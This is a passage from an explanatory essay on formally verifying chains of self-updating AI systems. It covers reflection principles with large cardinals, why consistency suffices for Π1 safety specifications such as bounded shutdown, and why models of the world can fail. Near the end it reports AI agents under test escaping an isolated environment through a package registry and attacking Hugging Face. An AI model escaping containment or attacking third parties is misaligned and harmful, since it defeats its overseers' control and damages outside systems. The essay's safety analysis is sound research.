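The general design also lets an update change the replacement mechanism. Fallenstein and Kumar handle this with a reflection principle, a theorem of the form "if φ is provable, then φ is true". Since HOL can't prove this about itself, they assume that a very large infinite set exists and use it to build a model of HOL inside HOL4. Everything provable in the inner copy of HOL is true in the model. Their software then proves, for a given φ, that φ means the same in the model as outside it. The software has about 1,800 lines, with about 1,000 lines of supporting proof.

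The large set has the size of a strongly inaccessible cardinal. This is an infinity, bigger than that of the natural numbers, that can't be reached from smaller sets by taking all their subsets or by combining a smaller number of them. One such cardinal justifies one use of the reflection principle. To allow for repeated updates, Fallenstein and Kumar use a series of them, each inside the next. Let Safe(t, v) mean that system v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The argument then runs as follows:

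1. People prove that the first system is safe until its first update.
2. The first system accepts a new version v only with a proof that, for every t, Safe(t, v) holds if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals.
3. If there are actually t + 1 of them, the reflection principle turns this proof into the fact that Safe(t, v) is true.
4. The first system is therefore safe for t + 1 updates.

A guarantee for ten updates needs ten nested cardinals. After the first update, the new version has nine updates left and needs only nine cardinals, so it can use the same argument for its own successor. Assuming a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger kind of infinity, is enough for an unlimited number of updates. Set theorists use this assumption fairly often, but it is much stronger than anything Candle's correctness proof needs.

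Fallenstein and Kumar suggest a more general extensible prover than Milawa. It would accept a new checker if everything the checker accepts is true, even if the old checker couldn't have proved all of it. In 2015 they left this design, and the application to a working self-modifying system, for future work.

It's unclear how much a chain would lose by never changing its checker. Fallenstein and Kumar cite a 1995 review by John Harrison of proposals to use reflection for faster proofs. Harrison found that reflection sometimes saved a lot of time, but he found no case where it made an otherwise infeasible proof technique feasible. Fallenstein and Kumar also note that reflection was later instrumental in Gonthier's proof of the Four-Colour Theorem. Speed matters more for proofs of many millions of lines, but a verified kernel can include a fast evaluator from the beginning, as Candle's now does.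 Because a change of checker is so valuable to an attacker, a frozen kernel seems the better choice unless it turns out to be unusably slow.

### Why consistency is enough for safety

The reflection principle covers every kind of statement, but a safety specification is usually a Π1 statement. Such a statement makes a claim about all cases, and a computer can check each case in a finite time. For example, Kang and Kim define a program P as safe if, for every input x and every number of steps s, running P on x for s steps produces no violation. "This statement has a proof" has the opposite form, Σ1, because a single example is enough to show that it is true.

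A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, which is a weaker property. Kang and Kim show that for Π1 statements consistency is enough, as long as the theory T includes basic arithmetic:

1. Suppose T proves that P is safe, but P is not safe.
2. Then some input produces a violation after some number of steps.
3. Running P on that input is a finite calculation, and T can reproduce any finite calculation. So T also proves that the violation happens.
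4. T has now proved both that P is safe and that it isn't, so T is inconsistent.

The difference matters for what people put in the specification. If a consistent theory of arithmetic is extended with the false axiom that it is inconsistent, the result is still consistent, by Gödel's theorem. But the extended theory proves that a program searching for a contradiction in the original theory will eventually stop, when in fact it will run forever. So a consistent theory can be wrong about what a program will eventually do, even though all its theorems of the form "this never happens" are true. This makes "the system eventually shuts down when told to" a risky specification. A safer one is "the system shuts down within 1,000 steps of being told to", which is Π1, so consistency is enough to ensure that it is true if proved.

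This also makes a chain with a fixed checker easier to justify. If every certificate proves a Π1 statement in T, people need to add only the assumption that T is consistent, not a series of large cardinals, to conclude that every system the checker accepts is safe. T can't prove its own consistency, but Kang and Kim argue that relying on this assumption is still a big improvement. All the systems then depend on the same claim about T, which logicians have studied for a long time, instead of each bringing its own untested safety claim.

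Milawa requires that a Level 1 proof exist for every proof a new checker accepts. This condition is not Π1 because nothing limits how long the search for the Level 1 proof might take. It becomes Π1 if the author also supplies a program that constructs the Level 1 proof within a stated number of steps.

None of this protects against a faulty kernel, which can accept a file that isn't a proof in T. The claim that a kernel accepts only valid proofs is also Π1, so people can prove it the same way as any other safety claim.

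A sound kernel will also refuse some safe successors. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, because computers have finitely many states. In principle, someone could check every state a machine can reach. But a machine with n bits of memory can have 2ⁿ states, and Kang and Kim note that for real machines this is far too many to check. Failing to find a proof is therefore weak evidence that a successor is dangerous. Repeated refusals could still give developers a reason to weaken the specification until something passes.

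### From the specification to the world

Even a perfect chain of proofs shows only that each system meets its specification in a mathematical model. In the 2012 discussion that Schmalz started, Lawrence Paulson wrote that he had never seen work spoiled by a soundness bug in a theorem prover, but had seen many projects spoiled by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Kang and Kim, the tests of that environment treated its package registry as a channel for downloading software, but the agents could also make the real registry send requests to other servers. A proof that the modelled environment was safe would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues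 that proofs about an agent's surroundings rest on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They would also monitor the running system for signs that the model is wrong, and switch to a simpler backup if it is. A chain of successors makes this harder because people have to compare the model with reality again for each new system, even though all the generations can share a kernel and a theory.
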